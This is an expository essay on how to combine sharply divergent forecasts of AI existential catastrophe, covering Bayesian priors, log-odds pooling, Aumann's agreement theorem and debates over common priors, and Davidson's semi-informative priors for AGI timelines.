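# Whose prior counts when combining judgments about unprecedented AI outcomes

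## What is a prior, and why does it change the combined forecast?

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence under discussion. Everyone who makes a forecast has one, and it affects the number they state. A government or research institute that combines several people's forecasts is therefore combining their priors as well as their knowledge. On many questions this hardly matters, because plentiful evidence brings people with different priors to nearly the same answer. Priors matter much more for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Informed people's forecasts of its worst outcomes differ by factors of a hundred or more, and there is no record of past cases that could settle the disagreement.

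In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had two groups debate for eight weeks whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median final forecast was 20% in the concerned group, which took the danger seriously, and 0.12% in the skeptical group, which doubted it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full account of the debate, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

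The ordinary average of these two figures is about 10%. Another common method, averaging on the log-odds scale (explained below), gives about 1.7%. These results differ by a factor of six, and neither is near what either group concluded. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) advises against averaging when experts differ this strongly, since the result may represent nobody's beliefs.

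### Belief, evidence and odds

The probability of rolling a six can be defined as the share of throws that land on six. The twenty-first century happens only once, so the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in it has to mean something else. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly to believe things and how to revise those beliefs, treats probability as a degree of belief. Betting gives a rough way to measure it. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 75% confident of a claim should accept a price of $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. If the same person were also 30% confident that the claim is false, they would pay $30 for the opposite ticket, spending $105 in total to collect $100 whatever happened. Arguments of this kind are one reason Bayesians hold that degrees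 of belief should obey the rules of probability.

Those rules leave a lot open. Someone who gives catastrophe 20% and its absence 80% satisfies them, and so does someone at 0.12% and 99.88%. What Bayesians add is a rule for responding to new evidence, which is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then

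posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the posterior is the probability a person holds after taking the evidence into account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example with American mortality figures. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen one died is 0.87%, or odds of 0.0088. Learning that the person was 75 or older raises that probability. About 57% of those who died were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who lived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10.1. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 0.089, a probability of 8.2%. A prior is always relative to particular evidence, so the 8.2% would be the prior for anything else you learned about the person, such as whether they smoked.

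Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 10 the example becomes −2.06 + 1.01 = −1.05, and a given piece of evidence moves everybody the same distance along the scale, wherever they start. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, recommends log-odds mainly because they make the strength of evidence easier to grasp. A person needs about as much evidence to go from 0.1% to 1% as to go from 1% to 9%, although the first change looks trivial in percentages. The medians of the concerned and skeptical groups are 20 percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about 208. To move from the skeptical median to the concerned one, a person would need evidence about 208 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

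### Different evidence or different starting points

People who share a prior can end up apart because they have seen different evidence. People who have seen the same evidence can end up apart because their priors differed. The final numbers do not reveal which of these happened, as some invented figures show:

| Source of the disagreement | Forecaster | Prior | Likelihood ratio of the evidence seen | Posterior |
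|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | High | 1% | 25 | 20% |
| Different evidence | Low | 1% | 0.12 | 0.12% |
| Different priors | High | 4.8% | 5 | 20% |
| Different priors | Low | 0.024% | 5 | 0.12% |

An aggregator, the person or formula that combines the forecasts, receives only the last column, but the right way to combine the two numbers depends on the earlier columns. If the forecasters hold different evidence, it makes sense to pool it. When the two bodies of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 3, which raises the common prior of 1% to 2.9%. Both forecasters should accept that figure once they have shared their evidence.

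If two forecasters disagree because of their priors, both have already counted the same evidence at the same strength, so neither learns anything about the world from hearing the other's forecast. Economists sometimes model this situation. *Slow persuasion* (2019), whose applications include climate policy, includes a case in which two parties have different priors and neither has private information behind the difference. Anyone who knows both priors can then work out one party's belief from the other's. An aggregator still has to choose a prior, and depending on that choice, the combined forecast could be 0.12%, 20% or something between.

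The same ambiguity arises when forecasters agree. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes a panel of climate experts who all give 90% to the claim that greenhouse gas concentrations exceed some critical threshold. If they all reasoned from the same information, the panel's figure should be 90%. If they started from a much lower shared prior and each reached 90% on separate private evidence, the panel has more evidence than any member, and its figure should be above 90%.

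Real disagreements are rarely this simple, because people may also assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. Where frequencies are on record, as with mortality or the error rate of a medical test, people can easily settle the likelihood ratio, leaving only the prior in dispute. But no record of frequencies gives the likelihood ratio of a theoretical argument that advanced AI would seek power. A strict Bayesian would count a disagreement about likelihood ratios as one about priors too, since a complete prior includes how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. What counts as a difference in priors also depends on how far back one looks. *The Complexity of Agreement* suggests that careers, friends and kindergarten teachers could cause two people's priors to differ. But if life experience caused the difference, the two may have shared a prior earlier and learned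 different things since.

The 20% and 0.12% forecasts come at least partly from different starting points. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everybody or that humanity will go on living alongside something smarter than itself. One participant remarked that "different reference classes point to different priors", where a reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster compares with the new one. These arguments don't measure anybody's prior, and neither do the groups' initial medians of 25% and 0.10%, which reflected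 what the participants had already read and thought about AI.

### Outcomes without precedent

Given enough shared evidence, differences in priors stop mattering. If both groups agreed that a body of evidence had a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the skeptical group would move from 0.12% to 92% and the concerned group from 20% to 99.96%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theorems showing that, under certain conditions, two people with different priors must be certain that their opinions will merge as shared evidence accumulates without limit. It also notes the common worry that this might take too long.

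Evidence about an unprecedented outcome may not accumulate at all. A regulator who asks whether a drug damages the liver knows what harm to look for and can estimate from data how often it follows a given dose. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI systems, contrasts this with AI, where many of the possible harms are "not yet imagined". In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities, whereas for AI the list itself is incomplete.

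CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a six-sided die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. A person might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, counting only the known star, but 4/6 when asked whether one could come up. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that probability is not always the best tool for expressing it. Giving a single probability anyway requires a prior, which in this example is a guess about what is on the three unknown faces.

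Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI are largely guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that they rest on theoretical arguments and expert judgment about things that have never happened, and that no standard method exists for producing them. As one would expect, they vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports public estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to between 10% and 25% for the heads of several leading AI companies. More information does not obviously narrow the range. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement.

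Forecasts of elections or inflation can be checked against what happened, but nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction. Survivors of an unrecoverable collapse, as Rosenberg and colleagues define it, would have to wait a million years to confirm it. Even reaching 2100 safely would be only weak evidence about which group had the better forecast. The skeptical group gave that outcome a 99.88% probability and the concerned group 80%, so the likelihood ratio in the skeptics' favour would be about 1.25. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible would then be only 56% confident in the skeptics' forecast.

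### Three meanings of "whose prior counts"

The question of whose prior counts can be about accuracy. Some priors may be more accurate than others, and an aggregator who could identify them would give them more weight. This is the natural reading for weather or elections, where forecasters build up a record. No such record exists for existential catastrophe, so any case for one group's accuracy has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how its members did on other questions.

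Whose prior counts can also depend on arithmetic, because every formula for combining forecasts gives some starting points more influence than others. Suppose the skeptical group cut its forecast from 0.12% to one in a million. The ordinary average would stay at about 10%, while the average of log-odds would drop from 1.7% to 0.05%. The choice of formula therefore determines how much a very confident skeptic can lower the combined forecast, even if the person choosing doesn't realize it and has no view about which group is right.

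Finally, it can be a question about authority, namely whose beliefs a minister, a regulator or a company board should act on. Dietrich and List separate epistemic grounds for a collective opinion (how well it reflects the evidence or tracks the truth) from procedural grounds (whether it fairly represents the people involved). The two can conflict, since fairness may require equal weight for every member of a panel even when some are plainly more competent. Dietrich and List also distinguish a consensus, which each member takes on as their own belief, from a compromise, which members adopt only when they act for the group. A member of the skeptical group could sign a report that puts the risk at 2% while still privately believing it is 0.12%.

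Even if nobody combines the forecasts, the question of whose prior counts remains. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the researchers behind the 2023 debate, points out that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts, their own and those of the people around them, and gives congressional hearings on AI as an example. A legislator who votes on an AI bill without having heard of either group still acts on somebody's prior, most likely their own.

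## Must reasonable people start from the same prior?

If all reasonable people had the same prior, an aggregator would not have to choose between the priors of the concerned and skeptical groups. Any gap between their forecasts would come from different evidence or from mistakes, and the aggregator could try to pool the evidence and correct the mistakes.

Much of economics takes a shared prior for granted. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) sets out the standard version. Each person has a prior probability distribution over the possible states of the world, where a state specifies everything anyone is uncertain about. The common prior assumption is that all these distributions are the same, so people can disagree only because they have updated on different information. Economists also call this the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who introduced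 it in the 1960s in his work on games whose players know different things. As Aumann remarks, economists adopt it whenever they write "let p be the probability" of something instead of giving each person a separate p. Models of auctions, insurance and bankruptcy depend on it, and so do some schemes for scoring forecasts that nobody can check.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 Aumann proved that people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". In *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of later work, Bonanno and Nehring (1997) state the theorem for two people who share a prior and update it by Bayes' rule on private information. If it is common knowledge between them that the first now gives an event probability a and the second gives it probability b, then a = b. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the two probabilities, both must know that both know them,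 and so on without end.

An example with four states shows how much this adds to ordinary knowledge. Two people, A and B, consider states 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely, and the event they care about is that the true state is 1 or 4. A can tell whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. B can tell only whether it is 4. Each knows what the other can distinguish. The true state is 1, so A knows that it is 1 or 2 and gives the event a probability of 1/2, while B knows that it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives it 1/3.

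Each can work out the other's probability before either has spoken, because A's would be 1/2 in any state and B's would be 1/3 in both of the states that A considers possible. So both people know both probabilities, and the two still differ. But the probabilities are not common knowledge. B can't rule out state 3, and in state 3 A couldn't rule out state 4, where B would be certain of the event. B therefore doesn't know that A knows B's probability.

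This changes if A and B tell each other their probabilities. A says 1/2, from which B learns nothing. B says 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. A then says 1/2 again. If the state had been 3, A would have started with 3 and 4 as possibilities, B's answer would have eliminated 4, and A's probability would have dropped to 0. Since it did not drop, B can rule out state 3 and moves to 1/2, so they now agree without either having mentioned any evidence. In their survey, Bonanno and Nehring credit John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis with the general result that, if the number of states is finite, people who share a prior and keep exchanging probabilities eventually agree.

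The probability they agree on need not be accurate. In the survey's example, two scientists both give a hypothesis a 75% probability, then run different experiments and arrive at 86% and 71%. By telling each other only their probabilities, they settle on 78%, although the hypothesis is false.

The proof of the theorem starts with the smallest set of states that A and B commonly know to contain the true one. A's information divides this set into parts. Because A's probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be a in every part, and so it is a in the whole set. By the same reasoning, B's probability in the whole set is b. But A and B have the same prior, which gives the event only one probability within that set, so a and b must be equal.

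The last step fails if the priors differ. Suppose A still considers the four states equally likely, but B's prior for them is 0.05, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.25. B now starts the conversation at 1/15 instead of 1/3. As before, B's answer rules out state 4 and A's repeated answer rules out state 3, so it becomes common knowledge that the state is 1 or 2. Yet A stays at 1/2 and B at 1/10, however long they keep talking.

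| States B considers possible | B's probability for the event, with A's prior | B's probability for the event, with the different prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/10 |

Neither person could observe anything that separates state 1 from state 2, so B's odds between them stay at 1 to 9.

### Bets that both sides would accept

Aumann's theorem starts from a shared prior and derives a fact about people's later beliefs. Other results work backward from people's current beliefs to whether a shared prior could have produced them. The test is whether those people could find a bet they would all accept.

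Suppose B offers A a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the state is 1 or 4. If they have the same prior, both like the deal at first, because A values the ticket at 50 cents and B values it at 33. But B would not make the offer in state 4, and A, who realises this, would accept it only in states 1 and 2. When A accepts, B learns that the ticket is worth 50 cents and wants to withdraw. With B's other prior, the deal goes through, because B still values the ticket at only 10 cents after A accepts.

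Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, explains that when the number of states is finite, people's beliefs could have come from a common prior if and only if there is no bet they would all accept. A bet here is any set of payments that add up to zero in every state. People accept a bet if they expect to gain from it whichever state occurs, which makes everyone's willingness common knowledge. Hellman credits the proof to Stephen Morris and, independently, Yossi Feinberg, and considers a later proof by Dov Samet the most accessible.

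In *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, Samet (1996) found another test for a common prior, which compares two sequences. One starts with B's probability for an event, followed by A's expectation of that probability, then B's expectation of A's expectation, and so on. The other starts with A's probability and alternates in the same way. If there is a common prior, the two sequences approach the same number for any given event. In the four-state example with equal priors, both approach 1/2. With B's altered prior, the sequence that starts with A's probability still approaches 1/2, but the one that starts with B's approaches 3/10.

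These tests concern present beliefs, and people can pass them even if their priors differed. Hellman gives an example with eight states. One person's prior is 1/9 for each of the first six states and 1/6 for each of the last two, while the other's is 1/16 for each of the first four and 3/16 for each of the rest. The first person then learns whether the state is among 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and the second learns whether it is in the first or second half. Each person's prior gave equal probability to every state within each of these groups, so both end up with the beliefs they would have had if they had started by considering all eight states equally likely, and they have nothing to bet on.

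All of this also applies to events that can happen only once. If one person openly gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance and another openly gives it 0.12%, both would like to trade a ticket that costs $10 and pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. The buyer expects to gain $10 and the seller $9.88. Nobody could collect the money, but the bet is used here only to compare beliefs.

Hellman also shows that people with nearly the same priors can expect to gain very little by betting with each other. The limit on this gain depends on the distance between the closest priors that could have produced their beliefs. For two people who openly give one event different probabilities, this distance is the gap between those probabilities. At 20% and 0.12%, no bet whose outcomes differ by $100 can give both people an expected gain of more than $9.94. If the distance were below one in a billion, Hellman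 notes, they might have to stake billions of dollars for each to expect more than a few pennies.

This makes the common prior assumption safer for economists, who can treat nearly equal priors as equal without going far wrong about betting. The bound is less reassuring about catastrophes. Forecasts of 0.12% and one in a million count as almost the same under it because they are only 0.12 percentage points apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about 1,200. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would want to know which was right.

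### Reasons for assuming a common prior

Harsanyi thought that rationality required a common prior. Hédoin (2016) explains the view in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* as the claim that perfectly rational people with the same information have nothing left to disagree about. Aumann likewise wrote that people who have always received the same information have "no rational basis" for different probabilities. Put like this, the claim is hardly an argument, since anyone who doubts the common prior assumption will doubt this claim too.

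Aumann offers some support for a common prior by asking why economists let tastes vary between people but not probabilities. It makes no sense to ask an expert what your tastes should be, but people do ask experts for probabilities, and they criticise one another for wishful thinking. So a probability can be better or worse in a way that a taste can't. This argument is convincing, and it applies to unique events as much as to repeated ones. Someone who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.12% because a higher number was too upsetting would be making a mistake. But the argument only shows that some priors are worse than others, and several could still be equally good.

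A more practical argument for a common prior is that economists' predictions are much weaker without one. Aumann describes a game in which whatever one player wins the other loses, yet players with different priors can each expect to win 3 units on average. If models allow that, it is hard to see what they rule out. *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris 1995) surveys the arguments for the assumption, and Hédoin follows it in describing most of them as pragmatic. Hédoin adds that economists already let preferences vary freely, which gives them just as much room to explain anything. Either way, forecasters have no reason to change their priors just because doing so makes a model more convenient.

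Aumann also notes that Leonard Savage, who developed the modern theory of subjective probability, liked to point out that all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. This merging of opinions, described earlier, needs observations that a one-off event such as existential catastrophe does not supply.

Hédoin doubts that reasonable people are guaranteed to agree even about repeated events. People who study the same long record may disagree about whether the causes behind it will stay the same, and two people can calculate the odds of a lottery differently if only one of them believes it is fair. Agreement is even less certain for events that depend on human choices. Suppose Ann picks her prior by some sensible rule, such as favouring simple hypotheses, and wants to predict what Bob will do. Bob's choice depends on his own prior, so Ann's rule works only if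 Bob follows it too, and she has no guarantee that he does. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem, because the outcome depends partly on companies and governments, whose behaviour depends on how dangerous they think AI is.

### The dispute between Gul and Aumann

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul objected to assuming a common prior under either of two readings of Aumann's model. In the first, people's priors are the beliefs they held at an actual time before they received their information. Gul objected that nothing in Bayesian theory requires those beliefs to have been the same. In the second, there was no such time. The model just records what people believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, and the prior is a by-product of the notation. Gul argued that it is then unclear what anyone would be accepting by accepting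 a common prior.

AI forecasters fit the second reading better. None of them had an opinion about AI catastrophe before learning anything relevant to it, so there may be no fact about what a forecaster's original prior was.

Aumann replied in the same year. According to Hédoin, he argued that the earlier time can be hypothetical. He proved that people who update by Bayes' rule, and who always have the same probabilities when they have the same information, must have a common prior. If their beliefs already differed at some actual earlier time, they must have had different information by then, and one can imagine a stage before that. Hédoin calls this defence tautological, because the requirement that equal information should produce equal probabilities is the common prior assumption in other words. That seems right. Someone who thinks that two well-informed people can reasonably differ will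 reject the requirement and so need not accept the conclusion.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996) give a better answer to Gul's worry about meaning. In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, they define a common prior using only present beliefs, and they illustrate the definition with an example of Gul's. One person knows whether it is raining. A second person does not, and gives rain a probability of either 40% or 50%. The first person thinks the second is equally likely to hold either belief. They do not give any event different probabilities that are common knowledge between them, so Aumann's theorem reveals no conflict.

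A suitable contract does reveal one. If it is raining, the contract pays nothing when the second person's probability is 40% and 22 cents when it is 50%. If it is dry, it pays 20 cents at 40% and 2 cents at 50%. The first person expects 11 cents from it whatever the weather, and the second expects 12 cents whichever probability they hold. These expectations differ and both are common knowledge, so no common prior could have produced these beliefs. The claim that people share a prior is therefore a definite claim about their beliefs today. Gul's other question, why they should share one, is still open.

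### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006) tries to give a reason in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. Everyone's prior has causes, perhaps genes or upbringing, and people have opinions about those causes. If you believed that fleas sing, then learned that experimenters had caused this belief by altering your brain, you would have good reason to abandon it. Hanson argues that more ordinary causes can undermine a prior in the same way.

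In the usual models nobody can be uncertain about anybody's prior, which makes it impossible to reason about where priors come from. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage at which people do not yet know which priors they will receive, and calls their beliefs at that stage pre-priors. The main requirement, which Hanson calls pre-rationality, is that your prior should be what you would get by taking your pre-prior and updating it on the news of who received which prior. If person i has pre-prior q and prior pᵢ, then for every event E

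q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Only person i's own prior appears on the right. So person i must regard this prior as informative about E and think that other people's priors add no further information once it is known.

Hanson illustrates the strange consequences with two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute this to different priors, neither can believe that they were equally likely to have had each other's priors whatever the size of the universe. Similarly, suppose two forecasters had priors of 20% and 0.12% for AI catastrophe. The first would have to believe that if their priors had been swapped, the risk would have been 0.12%, and the second that it would have been 20%. Each must think that their own prior somehow depends on the actual danger and that the other's does not.

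Ordinary explanations of why people differ don't support this. Siblings inherit different genes for reasons unrelated to the size of the universe or the dangers of AI, and no one has much reason to think their own upbringing was uniquely sensitive to such things. Hanson concludes that people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

Unlike Savage's point, this argument needs no repeated observations. It may even be more troubling for one-off events. A forecaster with a good record on elections has some reason to think their way of judging elections is better than other people's, but no one has a record on human extinction that could give them a similar reason.

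Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a later post restating the argument, reports that almost everyone who hears it seems persuaded but that summaries of the field rarely mention it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the argument as "not clearly right", but as a strong reason to accept common priors if it is right.

The imaginary earlier stage is doubtful because a pre-prior has to come from somewhere too, and Hanson does not assume that everyone has the same one. If having arbitrary causes discredits a prior, it should also discredit a pre-prior, and a person who gave up every belief with arbitrary causes would have none left. The argument also doesn't establish which prior people should share. Two forecasters who accepted it could meet its requirement by both adopting 0.12%, 20%, or anything in between. Still, the argument gives each of them a reason to be less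 confident in their own prior.

### Does lasting disagreement show that priors differ?

The simplest objection to the common prior assumption is that people disagree all the time. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes Morris's version: individuals with a common prior could never publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people often do. Similarly, if traders in financial markets had a common prior, an offer to sell a share would be a warning about the share, and under some further conditions nobody would trade on a difference of opinion. But Hédoin points out that people do trade assets because they disagree about the assets' value.

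The concerned and skeptical groups still disagreed after eight weeks of debate, but that doesn't mean they started from different priors. Lederman shows that Aumann's proof requires more than a common prior. It must also be common knowledge which prior people share, that they all update it by Bayes' rule, that they update only on what is true, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructs cases in which one of these conditions fails and people with a common prior openly hold different probabilities.

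A change to the four-state example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose both people still consider the states equally likely, but B thinks there is a 50% chance that A ignores other people and just repeats the same answer. In the original example, B could rule out state 3 when A said 1/2 for the second time. Now B can only treat state 3 as half as likely as each of the other two, and so moves from 1/3 to 2/5. A has in fact been listening. Both people have the same prior over the four states and have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they remain at 1/2 and 2/5 because B doesn't trust A to update. People who argue about AI risk often know far less about how their opponents think than B knows about A.

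Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows how hard it is to rule out a common prior. Suppose an asset is worth either $1 or $2. Its owner thinks the lower value has a probability of 2/3, and a potential buyer thinks it has a probability of 1/3, so the owner expects $1.33, the buyer expects $1.67, and both would welcome a sale at $1.50. If neither has private information, their priors must differ. But Lipman constructs another situation in which the two people share a prior and have private information. They hold the same beliefs about the asset as in the first case, both know this, both know that both know it, and so on for any finite number of levels, but not for the infinitely many that common knowledge requires.

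If we consider only a finite number of levels of beliefs about the world and about each other's beliefs, a common prior requires only that nobody gives zero probability to something another person considers possible. The two groups' forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, are both above zero, so they could in principle have come from a common prior, even if each group knew the other's forecast very well.

Lipman's constructions are artificial, since the number of states doubles with every added level, and nobody would use one to describe the 2023 debate. Different priors may well be a more natural explanation for the forecasters' disagreement. But an aggregator who wants to rely on that explanation needs evidence about how the forecasters reasoned, because continued disagreement alone does not establish that their priors differ.

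### One rational belief or several?

Philosophers discuss a more general form of the problem. The Uniqueness Thesis, as Lederman presents it, holds that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any claim. In the Bayesian version, there is a single correct prior, and a fully rational person's confidence in a claim is the result of updating that prior on their evidence. Permissivists think the same evidence can allow more than one rational opinion.

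This affects how an aggregator should regard the two groups. Two people with the same evidence might put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them is less than fully rational, and it would be worth finding out which. If permissivism is true, it might be that neither has made a mistake.

Standard economic theory supports neither group. *Rationality of Belief* observes that economists define rational beliefs, like rational tastes, only by internal consistency, partly to avoid having to say what it is rational to believe. Both groups could easily meet that standard, but so could someone who was almost certain that AI will destroy the world within a week.

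Permissivists can appeal to familiar cases. Lederman describes scientists who have argued for decades and jurors who have sat through the same long trial. They know one another's opinions and still disagree, yet they do not seem irrational. Such cases used to pose a further problem for defenders of uniqueness, because Aumann's theorem appeared to show that rational people with the one correct prior could never disagree while knowing one another's opinions. Lederman's examples let them reply that the scientists and jurors may share a prior but fail to meet one of the theorem's other conditions. This reply removes an objection to uniqueness but gives no reason to believe it.

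The main difficulty for uniqueness, at least for unprecedented events, is that nobody can say what the correct prior is. Harsanyi suggested choosing priors by criteria such as simplicity and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. This works well enough with four numbered states, but with AI the prior depends on how you list the possibilities. The prior for catastrophe is 1/2 if the possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, but 2/3 if they are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and neither. Simplicity does not obviously help either, since the skeptical and concerned groups both started from simple assumptions.

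Lederman also describes a more moderate position, on which rational people share a prior only within particular groups and subjects. For example, scientists with the same education might come away with the same prior about their own field. This is plausible for an established science, where training includes many worked cases, but less so for AI risk, where Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues noted that even people with similar training often disagree widely.

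Permissivism does not make every prior acceptable. Wishful thinking is still a fault, and a forecaster who learns that their prior is an accident of temperament has some reason to distrust it. But criticising a prior on either ground requires knowing how the forecaster arrived at it.

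## Where do priors about transformative AI come from, and can evidence override them?

When an event has no past cases, forecasters usually pick a reference class of other cases, look at how often or how quickly things happened in it, and adjust. People have used several classes for transformative AI, and they bear on different questions. Ambitious research projects suggest when someone might build advanced AI. The history of economic growth and the spread of earlier technologies suggest how fast it would change the world. What happened to animals when a more capable species arrived suggests what would become of people.

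### Counting years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk, Davidson (2021) worked out a prior for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the usual starting date of AI research, and has heard only how much time, labour and computing power the field has used and that nobody has built AGI yet. The prior is the probability this person should give to AGI arriving in the coming years.

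Laplace's rule of succession is the classic answer to problems like this. Laplace asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. For AI, we can treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assume that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure before the research began. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

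Davidson lets the number of imaginary failures vary. With one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, the chance of success in the first year is 1/(b + 1). After n real failures, the chance that the next year fails too is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). If you multiply these fractions for m years in a row, nearly everything cancels, and the chance that all m years fail is (b + n)/(b + n + m). So the chance of success within m years is

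m / (b + n + m).

By 2026, researchers had been trying and failing to build AGI for 70 years. With Laplace's b = 1, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. With b = 299, which means a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the ten-year chance is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

Davidson rejects Laplace's version because it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Its results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%, and if it is two years, it falls to 83%.

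Davidson uses reference classes to find a better estimate of the first-year chance of AGI. Davidson thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, Davidson's conservative reading gives AGI only a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. Another class is technologies that transformed work and society. If history contains two of them, the first-year chance should be below 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

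The table applies the formula to several first-year chances. Its last column counts research effort instead of years, as explained below.

| First-year chance | Yearly chance after 70 failures | AGI within ten years, counting years | AGI within ten years, counting research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
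| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI greatly reduce the yearly chance that an optimist gives it, but barely change a pessimist's estimate. In this model, those years can't justify a very low forecast, although people sometimes cite them to argue that AGI must be far off. Anyone who forecasts from the number of failed years and gives AGI less than a 1% chance over the next decade must have expected, before the research started, that it would probably take about a thousand years.

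### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year in the 1960s involved far less AI research than one in the 2020s, so Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the field's total researcher-years to date. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson takes as the normal rate for a research field. AI research grew by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so each year of it contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field.

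The extra trials add past failures as well as future chances, which limits their effect. Multiplying both n and m by 2.5 has the same effect as dividing b by 2.5. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, b drops from 299 to about 120, and the ten-year forecast rises from 2.6% to 5.0%. Under Laplace's rule, b is already so small that the forecast hardly changes.

Davidson also counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single system. That amount was growing much faster than the number of researchers, so this approach gives higher forecasts. In 2021 Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers and 15% counting computing power. The last figure involves more speculation, including comparisons with the computation in a human brain over thirty years and in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. After weighting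 the three approaches and allowing some probability that AGI is impossible, Davidson settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 changes

AI systems became much more capable in 2025 and 2026, but the chance of AGI by 2036 fell under this method. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, it fell from 12/379 (3.2%) after 68 years without AGI to 10/379 (2.6%) after 70. Davidson calculated in advance that the overall estimate of 8% should fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI.

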